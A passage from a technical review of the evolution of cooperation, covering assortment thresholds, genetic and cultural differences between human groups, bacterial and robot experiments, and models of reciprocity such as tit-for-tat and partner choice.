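b/c > [4s² + (8μ + 6)s + (2μ + 1)(2μ + 3)]/[4s(s + μ + 1)], with s = gν.

Here ν is the number of offspring per generation whose traits mutate, μ is the number that pick a strategy at random, and g = 1 − e^(−α) is the chance that a cooperator refuses to help somebody one step away. Some values:

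| Trait mutations (ν) | Chance of refusal at one step (g) | Strategy mutations (μ) | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 7.09 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 7.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 2.94 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 4.63 |

The sharpness of recognition and the rate of trait mutation appear in the formula only as a product, so cutting either one to a tenth harms cooperation equally. If traits rarely mutate, most individuals look alike, whether or not they are closely related, and cooperators end up helping defectors. Strategy mutation also harms cooperation, because it produces defectors who look exactly like their cooperating relatives. When strategy mutation is frequent, the threshold rises in proportion to μ.

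More trait mutation has no drawback in this model if there are at least two traits, and the threshold approaches 1 as ν grows. With a single trait, it approaches at least 2.15. These results assume that traits can change without limit, so lineages that have drifted apart rarely look alike again. Real scents and colours have a limited range. *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces* (Kroumi, 2026) gives each trait a fixed number of states arranged in a circle. Very frequent trait mutation then makes strangers look alike by chance, and the threshold goes to infinity at both extremes of ν and is lowest somewhere in between.

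With exact matching, a single two-state trait and μ = 0.5, the lowest threshold the formula gives is about 9.4, when ν is a little above 0.5. One such trait would therefore not be enough to support cooperation in a population with b = 3 and c = 1.

In this model too, strategy mutation always raises the threshold. Kroumi connects this to a dispute over an earlier tag model by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod. Roberts and Sherratt had objected that similarity is no use unless it reliably predicts who cooperates. The new result supports their point that unreliable tags make cooperation harder, but it also supports the reply from Riolo and colleagues, because a large enough benefit can compensate for an unreliable tag.

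### Does assortment itself evolve?

Populations might come to sort themselves more or less strongly over time. In *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, Nax and Rigos (2015) model this change as the result of voting. The index of assortment r is the same at every frequency of cooperators, and each person votes to raise or lower it after seeing their latest payoff. People who did well tend to vote for more assortment if their partner was of their own type, and for less if their partner was of the other type.

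Under the voting rule, in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the votes of a mixed pair cancel because the cooperator votes for more assortment and the defector for less. In a pair of cooperators, each votes for more with a probability of 88%, and in a pair of defectors, each does so with a probability of 12%. Assortment therefore rises when cooperators are in the majority, and cooperators increase when assortment, r, is above one third. A population that meets both conditions at the start ends up with full assortment and full cooperation, and one that meets neither ends up with random meetings and no cooperation.

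Nax and Rigos found that in all their games only no assortment (r = 0) and full assortment (r = 1) are stable, and that the payoffs determine which is more robust. They attribute the all-or-nothing result to sorting being free in the model, and suggest that costly sorting could explain the intermediate levels found in reality. The model also gives little reason to expect assortment to arise from scratch in a population of defectors, because they vote against it.

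*Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism* reaches a different result. In this model, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri (2021) hold the assortment of strategies fixed at p and ask whether people also come to sort by a visible group, such as a religion. The population has two groups, and people can cooperate with everyone, with nobody, or with only one of the groups. Cooperating with everyone always loses to cooperating only with one's own group, which brings in the same help and saves the cost of helping outsiders. Own-group cooperation in turn beats defection in a group that makes up a share β of the population if

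p > βc/[b + (1 − β)c].

With a single group (β = 1), the threshold is c/b. If b = 3, c = 1 and the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, the thresholds are 0.25 for the majority and 0.05 for the minority. The smaller group needs less assortment because its members meet each other at random less often, and so incur the cost of cooperating less often. If p is 0.1, the minority cooperates within itself and the majority defects. Everyone who follows the minority's strategy then belongs to the minority, so meeting someone with the same strategy also means meeting someone from the same group. Sorting by group therefore emerges at intermediate values of p, even though no one chooses partners by group.

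Letting assortment evolve can also change which preferences evolve. According to Bilancini and colleagues, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed that moral preferences can spread and resist invasion when people with the same preferences are more likely to meet. When Jonathan Newton (2017) let the degree of assortment evolve in the same model, the result no longer held.

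## How much assortment has been measured, and tests of the threshold

When a whole group shares the benefit of cooperation, cooperators spread if F exceeds c/b. For a measured F, one-off cooperation can therefore spread only if the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, is greater than 1/F. If b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of all variation would have to lie between groups. Both the threshold and this conversion assume that more cooperative groups can expand at the expense of others.

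### Genetic differences between groups of foragers

Any gene for altruism is still hypothetical, so researchers estimate F from genetic markers that selection doesn't affect. Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, collected 13 such estimates for peoples who recently lived by hunting and gathering in Siberia, Africa, Australia and New Guinea. Most of the genetic material dated from before the mid-1970s. F ranged from 0.007 to 0.170, with a median of 0.076. At the median, b must exceed 13 times c. Only three of the 13 values are above 0.1, so for most of these populations b would have to be more than ten times c.

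The values of F depend heavily on which groups one compares. The lowest, 0.007, is for local groups of a single people, the !Kung of southern Africa, whereas local groups from 18 southern African peoples have an F of 0.081. F is also high, at 0.149, between the Mbuti of central Africa and the San of southern Africa. Bowles also cites figures for the Yanomamo of Amazonia, who farm as well as hunt. F is 0.027 among neighbouring villages of one dialect, 0.084 among all villages of a dialect, and 0.137 among villages of the whole population. The necessary ratio of benefit to cost is 37 for neighbouring villages and about 7 for the whole population. Bowles argued that the wider comparisons are the relevant ones if most competition was between groups that spoke different languages.

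*Genetic differentiation and the evolution of cooperation in chimpanzees and humans* (Langergraber, Schubert and colleagues, 2011) raised two objections to the median of 0.076. First, some of the estimates behind it came from the Y chromosome, which only fathers pass to sons, or from mitochondrial DNA, which only mothers pass on. If women usually move to their husband's group, Y chromosomes stay within groups and differ greatly between them, while most other genes mix. Second, most of the groups lived so far apart that they would hardly ever have met, let alone competed.

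They therefore took published data on ordinary chromosomes from Africans, Aboriginal Australians, Pacific islanders and Native Americans, and compared only pairs of groups on the same land mass that lived within 500 km of each other. Shorter distances gave lower values. To compare humans with another species that makes lethal attacks on its neighbours, they extracted DNA from the droppings of 486 chimpanzees in 18 groups.

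| Groups compared | Sample | F | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers, Bowles's median | 13 estimates | 0.076 | 13 |
| Foragers within 500 km | 253 pairs | 0.005 | 200 |
| Foragers within 500 km, different language families | 14 pairs | 0.013 | 77 |
| Foragers and food producers within 500 km | 223 pairs | 0.011 | 91 |
| Food producers within 500 km | 539 pairs | 0.015 | 67 |
| Chimpanzee groups within 20 km | 25 pairs | 0.014 | 71 |

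A round figure for nearby human groups is thus 0.01, which makes the necessary ratio about 100. Only one of the 253 forager pairs reached 0.076.

Part of the gap between the two sets of estimates comes from how F was calculated. Langergraber and colleagues calculated it for two groups at a time, using a formula published by the geneticist Masatoshi Nei in 1973. The average of two groups lies midway between them, so each group is closer to that average than it would be to the average of many equally different groups. This makes F for a pair about half its value for a large set of such groups. Doubling the forager mean to correct for this gives 0.01, and cooperation would still need a benefit 100 times its cost to spread.

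In the island model, an F of 0.076 corresponds to about six migrants per group per generation, and an F of 0.01 to about 50.

Differences appear even smaller in newer data. Handley and Mathew note in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* that the largest F in an analysis of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 0.002. At that value, b must exceed 500 times c.

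All these figures describe people of the last century or so, while the question is usually about the late Pleistocene, which ended more than 10,000 years ago. Bowles thinks 0.076 is unlikely to be too high for that period. Average temperatures could change by as much as 8°C in under two centuries, and groups probably died out often. Survivors would then have settled the empty land in small parties, and F rises when groups have few founders. Langergraber and colleagues accept that nobody can say how well living populations represent ancient ones. They included farmers and herders partly because Pleistocene foragers may have lived in richer places than recent foragers, and so in denser and more settled communities.

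### Contests between groups

In the main model of Bowles's paper, altruists spread only by helping their group to win territory. Every site is full, as in Taylor's model of local competition, so helping a companion to have more offspring gains the group nothing. Bowles was therefore not claiming that early humans gave each other benefits 13 times the cost.

In each generation, a group faces a contest with probability k. A group that loses disappears, and a winner splits in two and takes over the empty site. Let a be the difference in the chance of winning between a group made up entirely of altruists and a group with none. Members also pool a share t of their payoffs and divide it equally, which cuts an altruist's disadvantage within the group from c to (1 − t)c. In large groups, altruists increase if

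F/(1 − F) > (1 − t)c/(2ka).

The factor of 2 is there because a group that wins a contest doubles and a group that loses vanishes. The left side is the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them, and the right side is the ratio of the loss within groups to the gain between them.

Bowles estimated k from evidence of warfare. Violence accounts for an average of 13% of deaths at archaeological sites and 15% in ethnographic studies of foragers, and Bowles calculated that fighting on this scale has the same effect as one decisive contest every five to seven generations. The paper sets k at one in seven. Studies of how foragers share food suggested a t of two thirds. There was no way to estimate a, so Bowles tried values of 1 and 0.5. When a is 0.5, a group of altruists wins three quarters of its contests and a group without any wins one quarter.

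The condition then gives the highest cost an altruist can bear, as a share of normal reproductive success:

| F | Two thirds of payoffs pooled | Nothing pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.013 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.005 | 0.2% | 0.07% |

In Bowles's preferred case, groups have 32 breeding members, altruists recover some of the benefit, and the limit at F = 0.076 rises to about 5%. War and food sharing could therefore have supported fairly costly altruism if Bowles's F is right, but only altruism with a very small cost if neighbouring groups differed as little as Langergraber and colleagues found.

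Critics cited by Langergraber and colleagues object that pooling, which involves sharing food and restraining bullies, may depend on the same altruism that the model is meant to explain. Bowles's later model, from 2009, left out pooling and considered values of F as low as 0.022. Three of the 253 forager pairs reached that level, as did two of the 25 chimpanzee pairs. Chimpanzees are the harder problem for this explanation because they die in fights between groups about as often as people in traditional societies, and their groups differ at least as much, yet they don't cooperate on a human scale. Something besides war must therefore separate the two species.

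F at a gene for altruism could also be higher than at neutral markers, because altruists might choose each other when a group splits. In the supplement to the 2006 paper, Bowles imagines a leader who leaves a very large group and tries to take followers of the leader's own type. The leader recognises the type of only a share ρ of the candidates and picks the rest at random. F between the two new groups is then ρ². If the leader recognises one candidate in ten, F is 0.01, the same as from random splitting into groups of 100. For F to reach 0.076, the leader must recognise more than a quarter of the candidates.

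### Cultural differences

Groups can differ much more in culture than in genes, because migrants and their children often adopt the customs of the group they join. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries. Their cultural data came from the World Values Survey, which asks people about their attitudes and beliefs. In *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, Khan puts their median values into the condition for altruism to spread. For each unit of fitness that an altruist gives up, the group must gain more than 14 units if the trait is cultural and more than 311 if it is genetic. These figures are (1 − F)/F, so F is about 0.066 for culture and 0.003 for genes. In the linear public goods game the group's gain is b − c, so b must exceed about 15c for culture and 310c for genes.

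Bell and colleagues acknowledged that modern nations may be a poor guide to the Pleistocene, when smaller populations would have drifted apart faster. But they doubted that neighbours in living populations ever differ by as much as 0.076. They added that their cultural figures were probably too low, in a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*.

Handley and Mathew studied four smaller-scale herding societies in Kenya. F between these ethnic groups was 0.087 to 0.215, so cooperation would need a benefit of between 5 and 11 times the cost to spread. Between clans of the same people, or between territorial sections of the Turkana, F was 0.002 to 0.058, which would require a benefit of at least 17 times the cost. All of these values are well below the one third needed when b = 3 and c = 1.

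A cultural F is also hard to interpret as assortment among cooperators because the threshold c/b holds only for fixed costs and benefits, which most norms don't have. Beheim and Bell give the example of driving on the left or the right. Two countries with different rules would have an F of 1 for this norm, but nobody makes a sacrifice by following the local rule. An F averaged over many norms mixes such conventions with norms that require real sacrifice.

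Punishment also changes the costs. Among the Turkana, men of a warrior's own age group beat and fine him if he shows cowardice on a cattle raid. Because of this, a man who fights may be better off than one who runs away, in which case fighting has no net cost to compare with F.

Beheim and Bell show that in some games where payoffs depend on how common a behaviour is, greater differences between groups can hold back the norm that is better for everyone. Extra assortment helped rare defectors in a similar way in one of the earlier games. A group attached to an inferior custom may likewise keep it longer if outsiders rarely join. The F of cooperation itself would be a better measure. Beheim and Bell mention one such study, which found large differences in contributions to a public goods game between camps of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania.

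Handley and Mathew also asked whether cultural differences predict who helps whom. They described 16 situations to several hundred people and asked whether the main character should help, or refrain from harming, a stranger from a particular group. The predicted chance that a person favoured cooperating fell by nearly half when F between the two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15. Geographic distance had no significant effect of its own, although it was closely correlated with F. Differences in norms about raiding were the best predictor. The Rendille were an exception, since they favoured helping the Samburu, a stronger people whose goodwill they depend on, more than helping another Rendille clan.

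This result fits the idea that competition between cultural groups shaped the norms, but it doesn't test the threshold. The study didn't measure b or c, and it links cultural differences to cooperation between groups, whereas the threshold concerns cooperation within them. People may also prefer to help those who share their rules for simpler reasons, such as knowing what to expect from them.

### Experiments on the threshold

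To test the threshold, an experimenter has to know c/b, vary r on both sides of it and see where cooperators begin to increase. Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller did this in 2011 with the simulated groups of eight whose mixtures of clones were described earlier. The individuals were robots that searched for food, and each could keep what it found or share it with its group. The experimenters set the relatedness and the cost and benefit of sharing, then let the robots' control systems evolve for hundreds of generations. In every treatment, Hamilton's rule correctly predicted the lowest relatedness at which altruism evolved, even though single mutations could have large effects on behaviour. Because the experimenters fixed b and c in advance, the result confirms the rule for additive payoffs but does not show what happens when the cost depends on the partner.

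Real organisms seldom have such simple payoffs. Colonies of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* spread over soft surfaces by swarming, which requires cells to secrete a lubricant that any nearby cell can use. In *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, De Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013) used a strain engineered to make the lubricant in response to a sugar, so that they could set how much each cell contributed. Cooperators alone covered a 9 cm dish within a day, while a colony of defectors, which made no lubricant, stayed less than 1 cm wide.

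The researchers then mixed the two strains in different proportions, put about a million cells of each mixture on a dish and counted them after 24 hours. The cooperators' share fell in every mixture. Colonies with more cooperators grew larger, but increasing cooperators beyond about half of the founding cells added little.

From these measurements they calculated what would happen if many colonies with different mixtures grew separately and then merged into one population. Their measure of relatedness corresponds to F, which is almost the same as r for colonies this large. In a population with 50% cooperators, the cooperators increase if relatedness exceeds 0.53. They increase at every frequency, and so take over completely, only if it exceeds 0.84. Between these two values cooperators and defectors can coexist, as in the textbook prisoner's dilemma, but here because extra cooperators add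 so little benefit once cooperators are common.

Such relatedness would be hard to reach in nature. Colonies that each grew from exactly two random cells would have a relatedness, F, of 0.5. If chance alone decided which cells founded a colony, a relatedness of 0.84 would require an average of 0.65 founding cells per site, which would leave many sites empty.

De Vargas Roditi and colleagues checked their calculation by combining the measured results of separate dishes, for instance equal numbers of dishes that began with 17% and 83% cooperators, and the combined results agreed with the model. They did not merge real colonies to see whether cooperators won, or measure b and c separately to compare the threshold with c/b. The experiment therefore locates a threshold for one trait under one laboratory regime, but does not test the formula that is supposed to predict it.

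The threshold depends strongly on how much fitness a cell loses by cooperating. Unmodified *P. aeruginosa* makes the lubricant only when it has carbon to spare, so production barely reduces its fitness. In the same kind of competition, these bacteria did slightly better than defectors even within mixed colonies, and the calculation showed that selection would favour them at every level of relatedness.

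The budding experiment by Kümmerli and colleagues tested only whether one pattern of dispersal favours cooperation more than another. An earlier bacterial experiment by John Chuang, Olivier Rivoire and Stanislas Leibler showed that the timing of mixing also matters. Their cooperators released a costly signal that switched on antibiotic resistance in the cells around them. This made a colony grow faster but didn't increase its final size, and cooperators became more common only if the researchers merged the colonies while they were still growing. When De Vargas Roditi and colleagues simulated a similar trait and let every colony grow until its food ran out, defectors won at every level of relatedness, because all the colonies ended up equally large.

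## Repeated meetings between the same two individuals

Most measured values of F between human groups are far below one third, which is too low for one-off cooperation when b = 3 and c = 1. But people and many other animals meet the same individuals repeatedly and can choose to help only those who have helped them. This behavior, called direct reciprocity, reduces the assortment that cooperators need. If meetings are frequent enough, reciprocators that are already common can resist defectors without any assortment.

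### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

Suppose two individuals play the donation game and, after each round, play again with probability w, called the continuation probability. They play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or 10 if w = 0.9. In nature, w depends on how long individuals live, how much they move around and how healthy they are.

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous through his computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod recounts on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that tit-for-tat was the simplest strategy submitted to the first tournament and won it. It then won a second tournament with 62 entries.

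Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat pays c once and then defects too. These are the total payoffs over all rounds, with the values for b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9 in brackets:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (b − c)/(1 − w) (20) | −c (−1) |
| Always-defect | b (3) | 0 (0) |

If almost everybody plays tit-for-tat and individuals meet at random, a rare defector earns b and everyone else earns (b − c)/(1 − w). Tit-for-tat therefore persists if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to

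w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, an average of 1.5 rounds per pair is enough.

However, a single tit-for-tat player cannot invade a population of defectors. It loses c to each partner, while the defectors earn 0 from each other. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, noted that always-defect is evolutionarily stable at every value of w. When w is above c/b, each strategy can therefore keep the other out, as in a stag hunt. If partners meet at random, tit-for-tat spreads only if its share of the population is above

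c(1 − w)/[w(b − c)].

This is half the population at w = 0.5 and 5.6% at w = 0.9.

### How much assortment tit-for-tat needs to invade

Now suppose that partners are assorted. A rare tit-for-tat player is paired with another one with probability r and otherwise with a defector. It earns

r(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − r)c,

and the defectors around it earn 0. Tit-for-tat invades if this payoff is positive, or

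r > c(1 − w)/(b − cw).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.33 at w = 0, where the game is one-off and tit-for-tat is the same as always cooperating. It falls to 0.20 at w = 0.5 and 0.048 at w = 0.9. At w = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 to each defector and earns 20 with each tit-for-tat partner, so it breaks even if one partner in 21 plays tit-for-tat. First cousins have a relatedness of 0.125, which is too low for cooperation to spread in a one-off game, but tit-for-tat can spread among them if w is above 0.71, or an average of about 3.5 rounds per pair.

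Axelrod and Hamilton's solution to the problem of the lone reciprocator was that a small cluster of reciprocators could invade a population of defectors. Members of the cluster have a proportion p of their interactions with each other, while defectors almost never meet them, so p is the assortment r of a rare type.

In the textbook game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, w = 0.9 gives the following totals. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each in every round, or 30. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 9. Two defectors earn 10 each. The cluster does better than the defectors if

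30p + 9(1 − p) > 10,

which gives p > 1/21, or about 0.048.

The donation game has the same threshold because an invader's success depends on how much it gains or loses compared with what two defectors get from each other. In both games, a tit-for-tat player gains 20 with another tit-for-tat player and loses 1 to a defector.

In the textbook game with random meetings, tit-for-tat keeps out always-defect only if w exceeds one half, and keeps out a mutant that alternates between defecting and cooperating only if w exceeds two thirds. In the donation game, w > c/b is enough to keep out both.

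### Invading takes more assortment than persisting

Assortment can also help tit-for-tat persist when w is too low for it to do so in random meetings. A rare defector meets another defector with probability r and earns nothing from it. Its average payoff is therefore (1 − r)b, and tit-for-tat persists if (b − c)/(1 − w) is higher, or

r > (c − bw)/[b(1 − w)].

The minimum assortment that tit-for-tat needs to persist depends on w, the probability that the same two individuals meet again. It is c/b at w = 0, as in the one-off game, and falls to 0 at w = c/b. Above that value of w, tit-for-tat persists without assortment.

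At w = 0.2, b = 3 and c = 1, the persistence threshold is 0.4/2.4 = 0.17 and the invasion threshold is 0.8/2.8 = 0.29. The two thresholds are equal in the one-off donation game because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the partner does. In the repeated game, playing tit-for-tat instead of always defecting lowers a player's total payoff by 1 against a defector but by only 0.5 against a tit-for-tat player, from 3 to 2.5.

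The invasion threshold is higher than the persistence threshold for every w above 0. If r lies between the two, the outcome depends on how common tit-for-tat is at the start. At w = 0.2 and r = 0.25, for example, tit-for-tat takes over if more than a third of the population plays it and dies out if fewer do.

| Continuation probability (w) | Average rounds | Invasion threshold for r | Persistence threshold for r | Share of tit-for-tat needed to spread at r = 0 |
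|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | It always declines |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.17 | It always declines |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | None needed | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.048 | None needed | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.005 | None needed | 0.5% |

Assortment below the invasion threshold still lowers the share of the population that tit-for-tat must reach before it can spread. At w = 0.9, an r of 0.02 lowers this share from 5.6% to 3.3%.

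### Neutral mutants open the door

These thresholds come from comparing only two strategies, but a repeated game allows a huge number of them. In a population of tit-for-tat players, everybody cooperates in every round, so a mutant that always cooperates earns exactly as much as the others. Selection neither favours nor opposes it, and it may become common by chance. Once too few players retaliate, defectors can invade.

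Suppose players meet at random, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. Let a share y of them always cooperate while the rest play tit-for-tat. A rare defector earns 30 from each unconditional cooperator and 3 from each tit-for-tat player, an average of 3 + 27y. Everyone else earns 20, so the defector does better once y exceeds 63%.

In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) call an invasion indirect when a neutral mutant has to spread before the successful invader can. They simulated evolution with a very large set of strategies, including every one that a finite state automaton can carry out. A finite state automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states, each of which sets a move and determines which state follows the partner's move. When individuals met at random, the population alternated between cooperation and defection and spent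 substantially more time in defection. No equilibrium lasted, because every equilibrium strategy has neutral mutants that other strategies can invade.

Defection can also collapse this way. In a population of defectors, a strategy that defects first and then copies its partner does as well as the defectors, because it never meets a cooperator and so never cooperates. If it becomes common, a mutant that always cooperates loses 1 in the first round and gains 2 in each later round, and it spreads if w > c/b.

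When van Veelen, García and colleagues added a small amount of assortment to the repeated game, the population evolved high levels of cooperation, mostly through conditional strategies. The two-strategy thresholds help explain why a little assortment has a large effect. At w = 0.9 and r = 0.1, tit-for-tat can invade always-defect directly, without waiting for a neutral mutant to spread. Cooperation becomes only slightly harder to undermine, since unconditional cooperators must make up 71% of the population, instead of 63%, before defectors can invade. As in the one-off game, r would have to exceed c/b to prevent this kind of invasion completely.

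García described the recipe for human cooperation as "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition" in the Max Planck Society's *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012). But if assortment is already strong enough for cooperation in one-off meetings, too much repetition can harm cooperation, because reciprocity can protect partly uncooperative strategies.

For example, let r = 0.4, b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. In one-off meetings, cooperators would take over completely. In the repeated game, suppose everyone defects for nine rounds and then cooperates, but defects forever against anyone who cooperates earlier. Members of this population earn 20 × 0.9⁹ = 7.7 on average. A rare mutant that cooperates from the start earns 20 with its own kind and loses 1 against everybody else, for an average of 7.4. The mutant therefore fails to invade, even though the population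 cooperates in only 39% of rounds.

### When group structure hinders reciprocity

*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) reports that population structure can also hinder reciprocity in games that favour it. The model divides 120 players into equal groups, ranging from 60 pairs to a single group of 120. Players repeat the donation game indefinitely with everyone in their group, and occasionally make mistakes. Each player uses one of the 16 strategies that give a fixed response to each outcome of the previous round. Players usually imitate successful members of their own group, and sometimes those of another group.

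With c = 1, dividing the population into small groups increased cooperation when the benefit b was 1.5 and reduced it when b was 3. When b was 6, everybody cooperated whatever the group size.

At b = 1.5, groups help tit-for-tat replace always-defect. The game has no fixed end, so the loss in the first round is negligible. A tit-for-tat player paired with a defector therefore earns the same as its partner, and each is equally likely to imitate the other. If both end up playing tit-for-tat, they earn more than pairs of defectors, and the strategy almost certainly spreads to the other pairs. A single tit-for-tat player therefore takes over the population about half the time, compared with 18% if all 120 players play each other.

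At b = 3, the important strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Two such players return to cooperation after a mistake, whereas two tit-for-tat players who occasionally make mistakes cooperate only half the time. In the undivided population, win-stay, lose-shift prevailed almost all the time.

In pairs it was vulnerable to a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. The payoffs per round for b = 3 are:

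| | Partner plays win-stay, lose-shift | Partner cooperates only after mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 0.33 |
| Cooperates only after mutual defection | 1.67 | 1 |

In the undivided population, the intruder earns 1.67 while the majority earns 2, so it fails to spread. In a pair, it still earns 1.67 but its partner earns only 0.33, so the partner imitates it. Always-defect can then replace the intruder. Pairs that play win-stay, lose-shift still earn more than other pairs, but at b = 3 this advantage is too small to offset what the strategy loses within mixed pairs. The advantage would be large enough if b were above 5.

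Someone who competes mainly with their own partner gains by making that partner worse off, which is again the problem of local competition. Murase and colleagues call strategies that never earn less than their partner "rivals", and selection favours them in small groups. Structure therefore helps reciprocity only to the extent that cooperative groups spread their strategies faster than rivals spread within groups.

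### Leaving a partner

In the models so far, pairs stay together until chance ends the game. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, let players leave after any round and get a new partner from the pool of unpaired players. Players know nothing about a new partner's past, which rules out reputation.

When individuals can leave their partners, a defector can move on before the victim retaliates. This rules out equilibria in which everybody cooperates from the first round, because a mutant that defects once and leaves would earn b = 3 in every round, while the others earn 2. Tit-for-tat is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

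Cooperative strategies can still persist if they begin with one or more rounds of defection, known as a trust-building phase. Graser and colleagues study one such strategy, here called the leaver, which defects in the first round, then cooperates, and leaves if its partner defects after the first round. The grim player also starts with one defection, but it responds to a later defection by defecting forever. When paired with its own kind, each strategy defects once and then cooperates.

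Grim players resist rare defectors better than leavers do. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.8, grim players earn 1.6 per round among themselves. A lone defector among them exploits its partner once, gets nothing more from it and averages 0.48. A lone defector among leavers keeps finding new partners to exploit and averages 1.33. For leavers to resist always-defect, w must exceed c/(b − c), which is one half here, rather than c/b.

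Once defectors are more common, leaving has the advantage because it creates assortment. Two leavers stay together for five rounds on average when w = 0.8, while a leaver and a defector separate after at most two rounds and return to the pool. In a population half leavers and half defectors, a leaver therefore spends 74% of its rounds with another leaver and a defector spends 26% with one, so r is 0.47. In a mixture of grim players and defectors, r is zero because nobody leaves.

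As with other kinds of partner choice, r is small when either type is rare. It is 0.30 if 10% of the population are leavers and 0.06 if 1% are. Leavers therefore cannot invade a population of always-defectors when they are very rare, but they spread once they make up about 5% of the population, while grim players need 12.5%.

Graser and colleagues compared evolution with and without the option to leave in simulated populations of 100, with benefit-to-cost ratios from 1 to 6 and continuation probabilities from 0.01 to 0.95. With the option to leave, cooperation was at least as high at every combination and 42% higher on average. They note that this percentage depends on the range of benefits they chose.

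One reason for the increase is that assortment makes indirect invasions harder. A mutant that cannot leave is neutral among leavers, just as always-cooperate is neutral among tit-for-tat players. But if defectors appear while both types are present, leavers avoid them and the mutants don't, so selection favors the leavers. This advantage requires mutations frequent enough for defectors to appear before the mutants that cannot leave have disappeared or taken over.

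The other reason is that populations escape from defection faster. In a population of defectors, a strategy that defects and then leaves is neutral. If that strategy takes over, a leaver can invade at any value of w. The leaver loses nothing to the residents, because they leave before it cooperates, and when it meets another leaver, the two stay together and cooperate. Without the option to leave, escaping from defection requires a minimum w.

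Graser and colleagues assume that players never make mistakes and that everyone in the pool is equally likely to be paired. If players could defect by accident, a single mistake would end a good partnership, so how well leaving works when mistakes are common is still an open question.

### Large populations and frequent mutation

Mutation, like assortment, can keep reciprocity from collapsing. In earlier models with random meetings, cooperation usually needed a benefit b that was large relative to its cost c, and win-stay, lose-shift needs b/c above 2. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found that intermediate mutation rates can produce high levels of cooperation even when b is barely greater than c. Mutants make the population diverse, which undermines defection more than it does cooperation.

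*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) extends this to populations of up to 100,000. Each player meets random partners, then either mutates or compares its payoff with a random player's and may copy that player's strategy. Strategies depend on the last one or two rounds. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, the population reached the highest possible average payoff in every prisoner's dilemma studied. In the donation game, cooperation stayed high until the cost of cooperating was 99.7% of the benefit.

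The result depends on several conditions:

- **Population size.** Many prisoner's dilemmas, and donation games especially, stayed at low payoffs with 100 players, and the main result appeared only with 1,000 or more.
- **Mutation rate.** With 1,000 players and strong selection, a population playing the donation game cooperated nearly all the time at mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%. Below 0.01% it spent more time defecting than cooperating.
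- **Kind of mutant.** Each part of a new strategy, such as the chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation, is set close to 0 a third of the time and close to 1 another third. If all values are equally likely, cooperation is much less successful.
- **Strength of selection.** It has to be intermediate or strong, but not extreme.
- **Length of the game.** In the main simulations, the game never ends, and players earn the average payoff per round.

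The last condition matters for the invasion threshold, which approaches 0 as w approaches 1. A tit-for-tat player that plays the same defector forever loses almost nothing per round on average, so it needs very little assortment. The choice of mutants also matters a great deal. For strategies that respond only to the last round, the mutation rule creates a strategy very close to tit-for-tat about once in 81 mutations. A population of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1% would get one about every eight generations.

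Large populations also stay cooperative for longer. Nowak found that cooperation usually ends because reciprocators drift towards being too lenient, which is the first step of an indirect invasion. In a large population, frequent mutation maintains a mixture of strategies that slows this drift, but in a population of 100, more mutation shortened the cooperative periods.

These simulations weaken the claim that reciprocity needs assortment to produce much cooperation, but they don't disprove the earlier result. Van Veelen, García and colleagues let any finite automaton appear as a mutant, while Nowak's players remember at most two rounds and the rule for creating mutants favours values close to 0 or 1. Which model is closer to nature depends on how often new strategies arise, what they look like and how many individuals compete. When relationships are short (w well below 1), a rare reciprocator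 still loses c to nearly every partner, and the assortment threshold applies.

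## Conditional cooperation in larger groups

A tit-for-tat player can stop helping a defector without harming anyone else, but in a public goods game, a member who stops contributing because of one defector also hurts the other cooperators. The usual counterpart of tit-for-tat in groups is therefore a conditional cooperator, who contributes in the first round and continues only if at least a fraction θ of the group contributed in the previous round.

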